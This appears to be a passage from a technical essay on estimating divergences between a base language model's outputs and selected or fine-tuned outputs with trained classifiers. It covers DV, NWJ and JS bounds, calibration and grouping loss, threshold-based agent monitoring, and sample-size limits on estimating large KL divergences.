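Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, note that a plug-in divergence estimate from an imperfect discriminator is biased and may be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. It can still be the best estimate available. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, compared several methods of estimating mutual information, which is the KL divergence between pairs of variables as they occur and the same variables paired at random. They used Gaussian variables, some transformed, for which the true mutual information has a formula.

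The plug-in estimate from a classifier trained with cross-entropy was closer to the true value than the lower bounds were, both on the Gaussian pairs and when one of the variables was cubed. I would not expect every classifier to do as well, since these were five-dimensional problems with fresh samples at every step.

In the same tests, a neural network trained on the DV bound sometimes gave values above the true mutual information. The theorem applies to exact averages, and Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that DV computed from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound. DV subtracts the logarithm of an average. When that average is computed from samples, its logarithm is, on average, below the logarithm of the true average, so DV tends to come out too high.

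NWJ has no logarithm around its average, so for a fixed T, the sample estimate of the bound is unbiased and its expected value is at most the true KL. The estimate from any one sample can still exceed the true KL, and according to *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019), the variance of both bounds can grow exponentially with the true KL.

This suggests training with one formula and measuring with another. Poole and colleagues found in 2019 that training T directly on the NWJ bound could be unstable, because the bound contains an exponential. Training on the JS bound gave log-ratios that were as accurate and less noisy, and putting those into the NWJ formula gave a valid lower bound on KL. For a language model's outputs, this means training an ordinary classifier with the logistic loss and then computing NWJ from its logits.

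### Why T needs data it was not trained on

The inequality holds for any T that we fix before drawing the samples used to evaluate it. Training breaks this condition for the training samples, because it chooses T to give a high DV value on them. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which T takes its maximum on every sample from p and is zero on every sample from q. The DV value on those samples then equals that maximum, which we can make as large as we like.

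Suppose selection did nothing, so that p = q and every divergence is zero. A network large enough to memorize the labels could output T = 10 on each selected training output and T = 0 on each base one, and the DV formula would then give 10 nats on the training data. Such a network could also reach almost zero cross-entropy on that data, which would put the JS "bound" at its maximum of ln 2. Memorized labels don't help on new outputs, so both values would be at or below zero there on average.

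Held-out data restore the guarantee, but only if they are not used to make any choices. Picking the best of 50 classifiers by their test-set bounds, or tuning η on the test set, selects partly for luck, so these choices should be made on the validation set.

### Bounds from cross-entropy and accuracy

The JS bound is especially easy to compute, because it needs only the loss that most training code already prints. With equal numbers of selected and base outputs, or equal weight on the two classes,

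JS ≥ ln 2 − held-out cross-entropy.

A classifier that always predicts 0.5 has a cross-entropy of ln 2 and gives a bound of zero. Dorent and colleagues also show that the gap between the bound and the true value is the average KL divergence from the true class probabilities to the classifier's, taken over the mixed pool of outputs. Every error in D therefore lowers the bound, whether D is too high or too low.

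For best-of-16, the true JS is 0.420 nats. The overconfident classifier (r̂ = r^1.5) gives a bound of 0.398, and the underconfident one (r̂ = r^0.5) gives 0.378. Both errors are much smaller than the same classifiers' errors for KL.

A bound on JS implies one on KL. Dorent and colleagues found the best possible conversion: for a given JS, the KL is at least the number y that solves

JS = ln 2 − ½[(1 + e^(−y)) ln(1 + e^(−y)) + y e^(−y)].

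No stronger conversion exists, because some pairs of distributions reach equality. One such pair is a base distribution and the outputs that pass a filter, where a share e^(−y) of outputs passes. A filter that passes 20% of outputs has a JS of 0.423 nats and a KL of ln 5, or 1.61. Best-of-16 has almost the same JS, so the conversion gives 1.60, although the KL is 1.835. With the overconfident and underconfident classifiers, the conversion gives 1.47 and 1.37. The first is much better than the NWJ value of 1.03 for the same classifier, but DV is better than both.

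With balanced classes, no classifier's accuracy can exceed (1 + total variation)/2, so total variation is at least 2 × accuracy − 1.

All that matters here is whether D is above or below 0.5. Replacing r by r^1.5 or r^0.5 never moves a ratio across 1, so both distorted classifiers still have the best possible accuracy, 89.0%, and give the exact total variation, 0.779. By Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 × (total variation)², so the KL is at least 1.21 nats.

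Sampling error is also easy to handle for accuracy, since each test output is classified either correctly or incorrectly. If a classifier labels 890 of 1,000 held-out outputs correctly, its true accuracy is above about 87% with 95% confidence, so total variation is above 0.74.

### Why JS and total variation saturate

These two bounds behave well partly because JS is at most ln 2 and total variation is at most 1. As the ratio r increases, the optimal T grows like ln r for KL and like r for χ², but it levels off at ½ ln 2 for JS and is ½ for total variation whenever r is above 1. An output that is 1,000 times as common after selection therefore contributes hardly more to JS, per selected sample, than one that is 100 times as common.

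Best-of-n makes the effect visible as n increases (again with no ties):

| n | KL (nats) | χ² | JS (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 0.420 | 0.779 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 0.605 | 0.945 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.676 | 0.992 |

When n increases from 100 to 1,000, the largest ratio and χ² both grow about tenfold and KL rises by 2.3 nats, while JS rises by only 0.07 and total variation by only 0.05. The best possible classifier accuracy rises from 97.3% to 99.6%, and a few mislabelled outputs could hide that difference.

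Small errors near the ceiling also grow when we convert JS to KL. If a classifier's JS bound is 0.02 nats too low, the KL bound drops by 0.11 nats at n = 16 and by 0.95 nats at n = 1,000. JS and total variation work well for showing that two distributions differ, but not for telling strong selection from extreme selection.

### What a lower bound can prove about a limit

Suppose that a developer promises to keep the KL divergence from the base model below 1.5 nats, and then deploys best-of-16, which has a KL of 1.835. Either DV value from the distorted classifiers, 1.67 or 1.75, would show that the developer broke the promise, if the test sample is large enough to rule out chance. The NWJ values, 1.03 and 1.45, don't show whether the promise was broken or kept. Anyone who took the underconfident classifier's plug-in estimate of 0.92 at face value would conclude that the system was well within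 the limit.

Now suppose the limit is 2.5 nats, which best-of-16 satisfies. The overconfident plug-in estimate of 2.75 would wrongly indicate a violation. The lower bounds are all below 2.5, as they should be, but they could also be below 2.5 if the true KL were 5. For example, setting T = 0 everywhere gives a bound of zero for any two distributions. We therefore can't tell from a low bound alone whether selection changed little or T is poor.

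So a lower bound can show that selection went too far, but not that it stayed within a limit, which is what most safety arguments need to show. For example, the first section's χ² limit on bad outputs holds only if the χ² put into it is not an underestimate. When bad outputs make up 0.1% of the base distribution, the true χ² for best-of-16, 7.26, gives a limit of 8.6%. The underconfident classifier's conjugate bound of 3.45 would give 6.0%, which is not a valid limit because some selection with a χ² of 7.26 reaches 8.6%.

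Upper bounds exist, but samples and a classifier aren't enough to compute them. Those that Poole and colleagues review in their 2019 paper need a known conditional density. Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, use the data-processing inequality, by which discarding information can't increase an f-divergence. If z is a hidden variable that accompanies each output x, then

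D_f(p(x)‖q(x)) ≤ D_f(p(x, z)‖q(x, z)).

Classifier-based estimates could help with models that reason in hidden text before they answer. The probability of an answer alone is intractable, but a developer with access to both models can compute the probability of each full transcript, including the reasoning. The KL between transcripts is an upper bound on the KL between answers. The bound may be very loose, because training can change how a model reasons far more than it changes the answers. An outside tester who receives only the answers can't compute this bound.

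## Calibration errors and what recalibration can repair

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match frequencies. Of all the outputs in a balanced pool to which it assigns D = 0.8, 80% should come from p. A classifier can rank outputs perfectly and still be miscalibrated. The distorted classifiers in the previous section multiplied every correct logit by a number a. They ranked all outputs correctly and had the best possible accuracy, but some of their plug-in KL estimates were half or twice the true value.

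A small error in D can cause a large error in a divergence because the divergence depends on the odds, r = D/(1 − D). Converting D to odds magnifies a small error by a factor of 1/(1 − D)², which equals (1 + r)². This factor is 4 at r = 1, 289 at r = 16 and about a million at r = 1,000. The log-ratio is also sensitive to small errors when D is near zero. For example, D = 0.001 and D = 0.0001 differ by only 0.0009, but their log-ratios differ by 2.3 nats.

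For the highest-scoring output in best-of-16, the overconfident classifier with a = 1.5 gives D = 0.985 instead of the correct 0.941, which makes the estimated ratio 64 instead of 16. Its probabilities are wrong by only about 4 percentage points on average over the pool, which would be harmless in many other uses of a classifier.

Using r^1.5 in place of r causes large errors in χ², whose true value is 7.26. The formulas E_q[(r − 1)²] and E_p[r] − 1 agree for the true ratio, but with r^1.5 the first gives 84.6, as the previous section found, and the second gives 1024/38.5 − 1 = 25.6. Even someone who didn't know the true value could tell from this disagreement that r^1.5 isn't the density ratio of these two distributions.

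### Where miscalibration comes from

Overfitting tends to make a classifier overconfident. Once a flexible network labels nearly all its training samples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by scaling up its logits, which has the same effect as a > 1. Regularization, such as stopping early or penalizing large weights, instead keeps the logits close to their starting value, usually zero, as if a were below 1.

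Unequal sample sizes bias the estimated ratio r unless it is corrected for them, and regularization can leave a subtler bias even after the correction. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, explain how this happens in boosting, which builds a classifier by adding many small decision trees. Training starts from D = 0.5 everywhere, and regularization slows the move away from it. If there are four base outputs for every selected one, the correction multiplies the odds by 4, so the starting point corresponds to r = 4. This biases the estimates toward 4, even for outputs that are equally likely before and after selection, whose true ratio is 1.

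They demonstrated this bias with samples from two normal distributions and a deliberately small ensemble of 100 trees. To reduce it, they give the two samples equal total weight during training, so that the starting point corresponds to r = 1. This is a reason to prefer weighting the classes over correcting the odds afterwards, at least for heavily regularized classifiers.

Poor overlap is harder to fix. Where p has many samples and q almost none, nearly any large logit fits the training data. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) discusses how classifiers tend to be worse calibrated in sparsely populated regions. After selection, r is largest in the regions with few base samples, so calibration tends to be worst where errors affect χ² the most.

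Awaya and colleagues also warn that their method can be unstable when the two distributions overlap poorly, and they mention comparing one distribution with a mixture of both as a possible remedy. With an equal mixture, the new ratio is p/(½p + ½q) = 2D, which never exceeds 2. This ratio is much easier to estimate, but it levels off at high r for the same reason JS does.

### Recalibration from the distribution of scores

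In *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015) proposed a repair that uses the classifier's output, either D or the logit, only as a score s(x).

1. Run the trained classifier on fresh samples from p and q.
2. Estimate the density of the score among the selected outputs, p_S(s), and among the base outputs, q_S(s). Because the score is a single number, a histogram or a smooth curve can do this even if x is a page of text.
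3. Use p_S(s(x))/q_S(s(x)) as the new estimate of r(x).

If s is a strictly increasing function of r, this gives the true ratio. To see why, take any set A of scores. The probability that a selected output's score falls in A is the average of r under q, counting only base outputs whose scores fall in A. Shrinking A to a single score gives

p_S(s)/q_S(s) = E_q[r | s],

the average ratio among base outputs with score s. If all the outputs that share a score have the same ratio, this average is their ratio.

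In best-of-16, the distorted logits increase with u, so recalibration recovers the density ratio 16u^15 for every positive a. Recalibration also removes any constant factor left by uncorrected class proportions.

Other methods fit a function that converts the old probabilities to new ones. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, which would be enough to undo either distortion. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that best predicts the labels. *Calibration in Context* (2026) interpolates between the steps so that outputs on the same step don't all get the same probability, and compares this approach with histogram binning.

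The top step of an isotonic regression can be a serious problem for density ratios. If the highest-scoring output in the calibration sample came from p, it gets D = 1 and an infinite ratio. With equal numbers of selected and base outputs from best-of-16 and a classifier that ranks well, this happens about 94% of the time.

Capping the ratios prevents infinite values but adds its own bias. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which reweights questions from one domain to resemble another, caps the classifier's ratios at their 95th percentile and rescales them to average 1. Capping and rescaling the exact ratios for best-of-16 in the same way would lower χ² from 7.26 to 5.74.

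Recalibration can also make a good classifier worse. Awaya and colleagues tested the score-density method on simulated data for which they knew the ratio. They drew 10,000 observations at a time, either split equally or with 9,000 from p and 1,000 from q, and measured the mean squared error of ln r̂. These are the results when the two distributions were normal with slightly different means:

| Method | 2 dimensions, equal | 2 dimensions, 9:1 | 20 dimensions, equal | 20 dimensions, 9:1 |
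|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted classifier, corrected odds | 0.043 | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.139 |
| Same classifier, recalibrated from score densities | 0.207 | 0.633 | 0.488 | 1.208 |
| Boosting with equal total weights | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The third method's error also nearly doubles when the samples go from equal to unequal, so part of the increase in error comes from having only 1,000 observations of one distribution. The classifier's error rises by more than that, as expected from the bias toward the wrong starting point.

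The poor results for recalibration come from the tails. The test used kernel density estimates, which place a small bell curve on each observed score, so the estimated densities fall to almost nothing beyond the last few scores. When the two distributions differed by a shift in one small region, the estimated ratio was infinite for at least one point in 26 of 50 data sets. A more careful calculation with logarithms removed the infinities, but the average error was then 18.5, compared with 0.047 for the classifier's own odds.

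The theorem holds for exact score densities, but when the densities are estimated, the extreme scores need special care. Wide bins with many samples from both p and q are safer there than a smooth curve. A simple Platt fit may do better than either if the distortion is roughly a change of scale.

### What a perfectly calibrated classifier measures

Suppose now that recalibration has worked perfectly. With balanced classes, calibration means that D = p_S/(p_S + q_S) at every score, so the estimated ratio is

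r̂(x) = p_S(s(x))/q_S(s(x)).

This depends on x only through the score. The plug-in estimate of an f-divergence is therefore

E_q[f(r̂)] = D_f(p_S‖q_S),

which is the divergence between the two distributions of scores. A score is a function of the output, so the data-processing inequality already implies that this is at most D_f(p‖q).

The direct proof is short and also gives the size of the shortfall. We have r̂ = E_q[r | s], and f is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

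f(E_q[r | s]) ≤ E_q[f(r) | s].

Averaging both sides over base outputs gives D_f(p_S‖q_S) ≤ D_f(p‖q), with equality if outputs with the same score also have the same ratio. For χ², the right side exceeds the left by E_q[Var_q(r | s)], the average variance of the true ratio among base outputs with the same score.

A calibrated classifier's plug-in estimate is thus a lower bound on the true divergence, apart from sampling error. For KL, it also equals the NWJ and DV values, since r̂ averages 1 under q. Calibration corrects overestimates, but it can't recover differences between the distributions that the classifier's score doesn't reflect.

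In the extreme case, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly calibrated on a balanced pool, but it gives r̂ = 1 everywhere and a divergence of zero for any p and q. A more realistic case is a classifier for best-of-16 with just two scores, one for outputs above the 83.1st percentile, where r crosses 1, and one for outputs below it. Once calibrated, it gives a ratio of 5.62 above that point and 0.0625 below it. Its accuracy is still the best possible, 89.0%.

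| Estimated ratio in best-of-16 | Highest r̂ | Average of r̂ under q | χ² as E_q[(r̂ − 1)²] | χ² as E_p[r̂] − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (correct) | 16 | 1 | 7.26 | 7.26 |
| r^1.5 | 64 | 2.72 | 84.6 | 25.6 |
| r^0.5 | 4 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 1.72 |
| Two scores, calibrated | 5.62 | 1 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| D = 0.5 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Recalibration would make the second and third rows match the first. It would leave the last two unchanged, because those classifiers are already calibrated. The two-score classifier also underestimates KL, giving 1.49 nats instead of 1.835.

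*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a calibration curve can correct a classifier even if the classifier's ratio approximates the true one poorly. A good calibration curve is therefore little evidence that the ratio is right.

### Grouping loss

The standard name for this missing part is grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition, due to Kull and Flach, of a classifier's expected loss into three parts:

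expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the observed frequencies at each score. Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among samples that share a score. Even an ideal classifier would have some irreducible loss, because some outputs could have come from either distribution.

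For the logistic loss on a balanced pool, the irreducible loss is ln 2 − JS(p, q), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A calibrated classifier's loss is ln 2 minus the JS between its score distributions under p and q. The grouping loss is the difference between these two losses, so it equals the part of JS(p, q) that the scores don't capture. For the two-score classifier, this is 0.420 − 0.357 = 0.063 nats.

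We can't compute grouping loss directly without the true probabilities, but we can estimate part of it by splitting samples with similar scores into subgroups. Suppose half the pooled outputs with D = 0.8 are short and half are long, and 95% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones came from p. The classifier is calibrated at 0.8 and gives them all a ratio of 4, but the average ratio is 19 for the short outputs and 1.86 for the long ones. Among base outputs with this score, r² averages at least 48, while squaring the classifier's ratio gives only 16, so the estimate of χ² is far too low.

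Perez-Lebel and colleagues turned this idea into an estimator. They divide the scores into bins (15 is typical) and, on half of the data, grow a decision tree inside each bin to find regions where the labels differ. On the other half, they measure how often each region's samples belong to each class. The spread of these frequencies between regions gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, once they correct for having few samples per region and for scores varying within a bin. Without these corrections, the estimator substantially overestimated the loss in their simulations.

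They applied it to 15 image classifiers, using 30,000 paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of familiar objects. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and isotonic recalibration did not reduce it. They found little or none on ordinary photographs from the standard test set. They saw the same pattern in a language model they had fine-tuned to recognize five topics in a set of questions. The model had grouping loss on five new topics, but they found no evidence of any on the topics it had learned.

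This is mildly reassuring for a classifier that compares p and q on the kinds of prompts it was trained on, but it is a reason for caution with new kinds of prompts. A low estimate doesn't prove that the true value is low, because the estimator gives only a lower bound and the tree may have missed the regions that matter.

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can also miss errors that cancel. It compares the average predicted probability with the observed frequency in each bin, so overconfidence on one kind of output can offset underconfidence on another. Barbera and colleagues therefore compare each prediction with the frequencies among samples that are nearby in the network's internal representation, and they train a network to match those local frequencies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this reduced the largest local error by about 64% and the average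 by 36%. But the method can only correct for differences that the representation retains.

### Checks on the estimated ratio

Since a reliability plot is not enough, the two checks from the second section become more important. The average of r̂ under q should be 1, but it is 2.72 for the overconfident classifier and 0.47 for the underconfident one, so both fail the first check. Dividing r̂ by its average makes the new average 1 but repairs little else. The overconfident estimate, r^1.5, becomes 23.5u^22.5, and its χ² under q falls from 84.6 to 11.0, which is still about 50% too high. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* also notes that normalization doesn't repair a classifier's local errors.

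The second check is stronger. It tests whether the base outputs, once reweighted, reproduce the averages of the selected ones. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jung and Yang, 2026) states that the true ratio reproduces the average of every bounded function, and that no other weighting does. In practice we can check only some functions, and a wrong ratio can reproduce the averages of all the ones we check.

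In best-of-16, the average base quantile u of a selected output is 16/17, or 0.941. Reweighting base outputs with the normalized r^1.5 gives 0.959. Reweighting them with the two-score classifier gives 0.890, even though its calibration plot is perfect, so comparing averages can reveal errors that the plot misses. For text, refusal rate and topic are worth checking as well as length and score. The check is most informative for functions that didn't guide the training or the recalibration.

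Jung and Yang also show how to correct a ratio that fails. They multiply r̂ by exp(ξ·f(x)), where f is the feature whose average is wrong, then rescale and choose ξ so that the averages match. The corrected ratio is the closest to r̂ in KL divergence among all ratios that average 1 and balance f. If f is the classifier's logit, the correction raises r̂ to a power, and in our example it recovers r exactly. The equation for ξ is then the same one we get by maximizing the bound of Birrell and colleagues over the scale η. If f is something else, the correction fixes the average of f but may leave other averages wrong.

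For a more general version of the check, Cranmer and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish selected samples from reweighted base samples. If it does better than chance on held-out data, r̂ is wrong somewhere. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that r̂ is right, since both classifiers may be unable to represent the same features.

Independently trained classifiers should also agree. If several networks with different random starting weights give very different ratios for the same output, most of them must be wrong. But agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend much on the starting weights. For example, ten networks that all read only the first 500 tokens of each response can agree closely and still all miss a change later in the text.

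Awaya and colleagues calculate a Bayesian interval for ln r at each point. In one 20-dimensional test, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. But they rarely fell entirely on the wrong side of zero, so they were more reliable for judging whether an output had become more or less common than for judging by how much. When the team split one sample of gut bacteria measurements into two random halves, the 95% intervals for all 411 held-out measurements contained zero, the correct value.

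Particle physicists have developed these checks furthest, because an error in the ratio leads directly to an error in a physical measurement. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), from the ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, averages the ratios of many networks and plots calibration curves for the result. It also checks that reweighted simulated collisions match the target distribution, including for a quantity that the networks did not use in training. It notes that the new network in the second-classifier check can be larger than the ones it tests.

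One purpose of the average-ratio check is to detect rounding errors near D = 0 and D = 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, D rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, so computing r from the logit is safer than computing it from D.

Later work in physics uses the same method. *Model-Agnostic Search for New Physics in the Presence of Imperfect Background* (2026) obtains its density ratio from a classifier's odds, following Cranmer and colleagues. *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (2026) normalizes the ratio before using it, because an error in its overall scale can look like a change in the signal rate, which the search is trying to measure. Physicists have a great advantage over people studying a language model's outputs, because their simulators can produce fresh samples with known parameters. Best-of-n sampling can play a similar role for text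 because its ratio is known. Checking that a classifier gives about 1.8 nats for best-of-16 is a test that a calibration plot can't replace.

### Thresholds that don't need accurate ratios

Some applications use the ratio only to make a decision. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors AI agents as they work through a task, to stop runs that are going to fail. A separate model, the verifier, scores the agent after each step. A logistic regression uses these scores to estimate how many times more likely the sequence of scores so far is among failing runs than among successful ones. The monitor stops a run when this ratio exceeds a threshold.

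If the ratio were exact, a threshold of 1/α would limit false alarms, meaning successful runs that the monitor stops, to a share α. This follows from Ville's inequality, which limits how often such a ratio ever becomes large during a successful run. An estimated ratio carries no such guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore choose the threshold on separate data:

1. Set aside some runs that the classifier was not trained on and keep the successful ones.
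2. Record the highest value that the estimated ratio reaches in each.
3. Sort these values and choose one near the top as the threshold. A binomial calculation determines how near.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of these runs, the false-alarm rate is then at most α. The proof does not assume that the estimated ratio is accurate, because the threshold is set from this estimate's own values in successful runs. It does assume that future successful runs come from the same distribution. The method also needs enough data to stop any run. With α = 9% and δ = 1%, for example, it needs at least 49 successful runs.

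Even with a calibrated verifier, a stopping rule can end every run that would have succeeded. Suppose that 10% of runs would succeed if left to finish, and that the verifier gives every run a 10% chance of success. The verifier is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that stops any run with less than a 20% chance stops all of them.

In the experiments, an accurate ratio still helped to catch more failures. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, *E-valuator* stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones, with a false-alarm limit of 40%. The same threshold procedure applied to the verifier's raw scores also stayed within the limit but stopped only 36% of the failing runs. A variant of Ville's threshold with the estimated ratios stopped 84% of the failing runs but had 41% false alarms, just over the limit.

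The same approach works for recognizing selected outputs. In best-of-16, a threshold that flags 1% of held-out base outputs will flag 14.9% of selected ones, and it flags the same outputs whether the classifier's estimate is r, r^0.5 or r^1.5. The difference between the two rates, 0.139, is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the distributions. The true distance is 0.779, so a threshold chosen to avoid false alarms can be poor for measuring how far selection has moved the distribution.

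## Large divergences and the limit set by the number of samples

As selection moves a model's outputs further from the base distribution, a classifier can tell them from base outputs more easily, but the size of the shift becomes harder to estimate. Once almost every output is identifiable, many different estimated ratios give nearly perfect accuracy, and a sample of ordinary size is too small to determine which is right.

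Language models reach this point easily because KL adds up over the length of a response. If fine-tuning changes a model's next-token distributions by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the KL over a 400-token response is 20 nats. Best-of-n would need an n of about 1.3 billion to reach the same KL.

### Why near-perfect accuracy leaves the ratio open

Suppose for simplicity that each output is a single number. Let q be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let p be a normal distribution with mean 6.32 and the same standard deviation. The KL is then 6.32²/2, or 20 nats, and the correct logit is 6.32x − 20. As in the best-of-16 example, we multiply this logit by a number a.

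| Multiplier a | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Plug-in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.92% | 0.0041 | 10 nats |
| 1 (correct) | 99.92% | 0.0022 | 20 nats |
| 2 | 99.92% | 0.0031 | 40 nats |

Guessing would give a cross-entropy of 0.693, so all three of these look excellent. With 1,000 outputs from each distribution, the classifiers would mislabel fewer than two on average, and the best-fitting a depends heavily on those one or two errors. In about a fifth of such samples, they mislabel none. Training then keeps increasing a, which produces the overconfidence described in the previous section.

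Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They demonstrated it on a case with no other source of error. Both distributions were normal with mean 0, but p had a standard deviation of one millionth and q had a standard deviation of 1. The true log-ratio is a constant plus a multiple of x². They fixed the constant at its true value, so the classifier had only the multiple to learn, and they found its best value by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from correct. Over the range of sample sizes they tried, an exponential increase in samples reduced the error only linearly.

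The two densities cross about 5.3 millionths from zero, and outputs are likelier under p than under q only if they lie closer to zero than that. About four in a million base samples fall in that range, so a set of 10,000 will most likely have none there. The closest base sample is typically more than 100 millionths from zero, and a classifier that puts the crossing point anywhere between the samples from p and that base sample separates the two sets perfectly.

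For neural classifiers, Rhodes and colleagues found that estimates usually worked when the KL was below about 20 nats and were often severely inaccurate above that. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and estimates can fail below it, as in their one-parameter example, where the KL is only 13.3 nats.

### The ln N theorem

More data or a better estimator might seem to be the answer. McAllester and Stratos proved how little any estimator can guarantee. Let B be a rule that computes a number from N base samples, and allow it complete knowledge of p as well. Suppose that B is a valid lower bound with confidence 1 − δ whatever the distributions are, meaning that for every p and q,

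B ≤ KL(p‖q) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Then for every p and q, and any N of at least 2,

B ≤ ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

A method that gives valid lower bounds on the KL 99% of the time must give a bound no higher than ln N at least 96% of the time, where N is the number of samples, even if the true KL is in the hundreds. The proof constructs a second base distribution that can't be reliably distinguished from the first by sampling.

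1. Mix a little of p into q: let q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.
2. Since q̃(x) is at least p(x)/N everywhere, the ratio p/q̃ never exceeds N. Hence KL(p‖q̃) ≤ ln N.
3. To draw from q̃, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability 1/N, then draw from p on heads and from q on tails. The probability that N tosses all come up tails is (1 − 1/N)^N. This is 1/4 for N = 2 and rises toward 1/e, or 37%.
4. If all the tosses are tails, the N samples are distributed exactly as if they had come from q.
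5. Suppose now that B exceeded ln N more than 4δ of the time on samples from q. On samples from q̃, it would then exceed ln N more than ¼ × 4δ = δ of the time. But ln N is at least the true KL for q̃, so B would be wrong too often, which contradicts the assumption that it is valid.

For a language model, q̃ with N = 1,000 is a base model that writes exactly as the tuned model would in one in 1,000 responses. Someone who has seen 1,000 base responses can't rule out that the base model does this.

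With 1,000 base samples, the highest bound that any such method can guarantee is 6.9 nats. A million samples raise it to 13.8. Guaranteeing 20 nats takes e^20 samples, about 485 million, and 50 nats takes about 5 × 10^21. These are minimums, and a real classifier may need many more. Extra selected outputs don't raise the limit, because the theorem holds even when p is known completely.

The theorem doesn't affect weak selection. The KL divergence of a best-of-n distribution from its base is always below ln n, so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone with at least n base samples from estimating it.

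The same mixture limits what samples can guarantee about other measures that depend on large ratios. The largest ratio under q̃ is at most N and χ² is at most N − 1, so no distribution-free lower bound can reliably exceed those values either. Replacing q by q̃ barely changes total variation, however, multiplying it by 1 − 1/N, so a few hundred test outputs can already give a useful bound on it.

The earlier paper that introduced MINE, a neural estimator based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound, included a theorem that the required number of samples grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misapplied an inequality by treating e^T as if it had the same limited range as T, when the range of e^T is exponentially larger.

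A limit also applies when the ratio is known but few outputs are available to average it over. In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) consider the average of ln(p/q) over outputs from a third distribution, such as a later version of the model. Even when p and q are known exactly, the width of a distribution-free confidence interval for this average is, with high probability, at least the KL from the third distribution to p, plus the KL from it to q, minus 2 ln N, where N is now the number of outputs from the third distribution. If the two KLs add up to 40 nats and N is 1,000, the interval is at least 26 nats wide.

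### Exponential variance

The theorem is about guarantees, but ordinary estimates run into trouble at about the same point. Both lower bounds on KL from the third section use the average of r̂ over base outputs. Suppose that the classifier is perfect, so that r̂ = r and the true average is 1. The variance of r under q is χ², and by Jensen's inequality

χ² + 1 = E_p[r] ≥ exp(E_p[ln r]) = e^KL.

*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* shows that the average density ratio over n base samples has a variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n. For best-of-16 selection, a standard error of 0.1 requires 726 base samples. For a KL divergence of 20 nats, the same standard error requires at least 48.5 billion.

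With fewer samples, the average is usually far too low, because the rare outputs that should raise it are missing. For the two normal distributions in the table above, the largest of 10,000 base samples is typically around 3.7. Even if a perfect classifier gives the correct ratio, base outputs below 3.7 contribute only about 0.005 to an average that should be 1. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate, which is meant to be a lower bound, would then typically be about 25 nats, 5 above the true value.

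Estimators can avoid the variance by accepting bias. One option is to clip the ratio when averaging it, as the same paper's estimator, SMILE, does. Another is contrastive estimation, in which a network has to pick the true partner of an item from a batch of n candidates. Its estimates vary little, but they can never exceed ln n. The true value doubles when the data consist of two independent copies of the same problem, and the paper also tested whether the estimates do. On images, the classifier-based estimators failed this test when the true value was high. The test would be easy to adapt to text by giving the classifier responses to two unrelated prompts at once.

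A different loss doesn't solve the problem. *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation* (Kitazawa, 2024) derives a loss that avoids several known training difficulties, including runaway values on the training samples. Training became more stable, but the error in the ratio still rose steeply with the KL divergence of the data, and the new loss was no more accurate than a KL-based one.

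### What classifiers report in practice

Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, found that classifiers underestimate large KL divergences even when trained to optimality. They worked with variational autoencoders, networks that turn each image into a random code. Ideally, the codes as a whole follow a standard normal distribution. Rosca and colleagues measured how far the codes departed from this distribution, using both a slow numerical calculation and classifiers.

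For coloured handwritten digits, the calculation gave 12.3 nats, while ordinary classifiers gave 2.3 to 3.3. For photographs of faces, it gave 100.3 nats, while the classifiers gave 14.8 to 19.0. Using up to ten layers of 5,000 units made little difference. Adding noise inside the network made the estimates too high, at 25,813 nats for the digits and 720,141 for the faces. Rosca and colleagues report that this noise made the classifier better but also more confident.

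A shortage of samples is probably not the main reason for the low figure on the digits. At 12.3 nats, the ln N limit requires about 220,000 samples, and training ran for 500,000 steps with new samples available at each step. The classifier may have been unable to learn the difference between the two distributions, a problem that remains even with unlimited samples.

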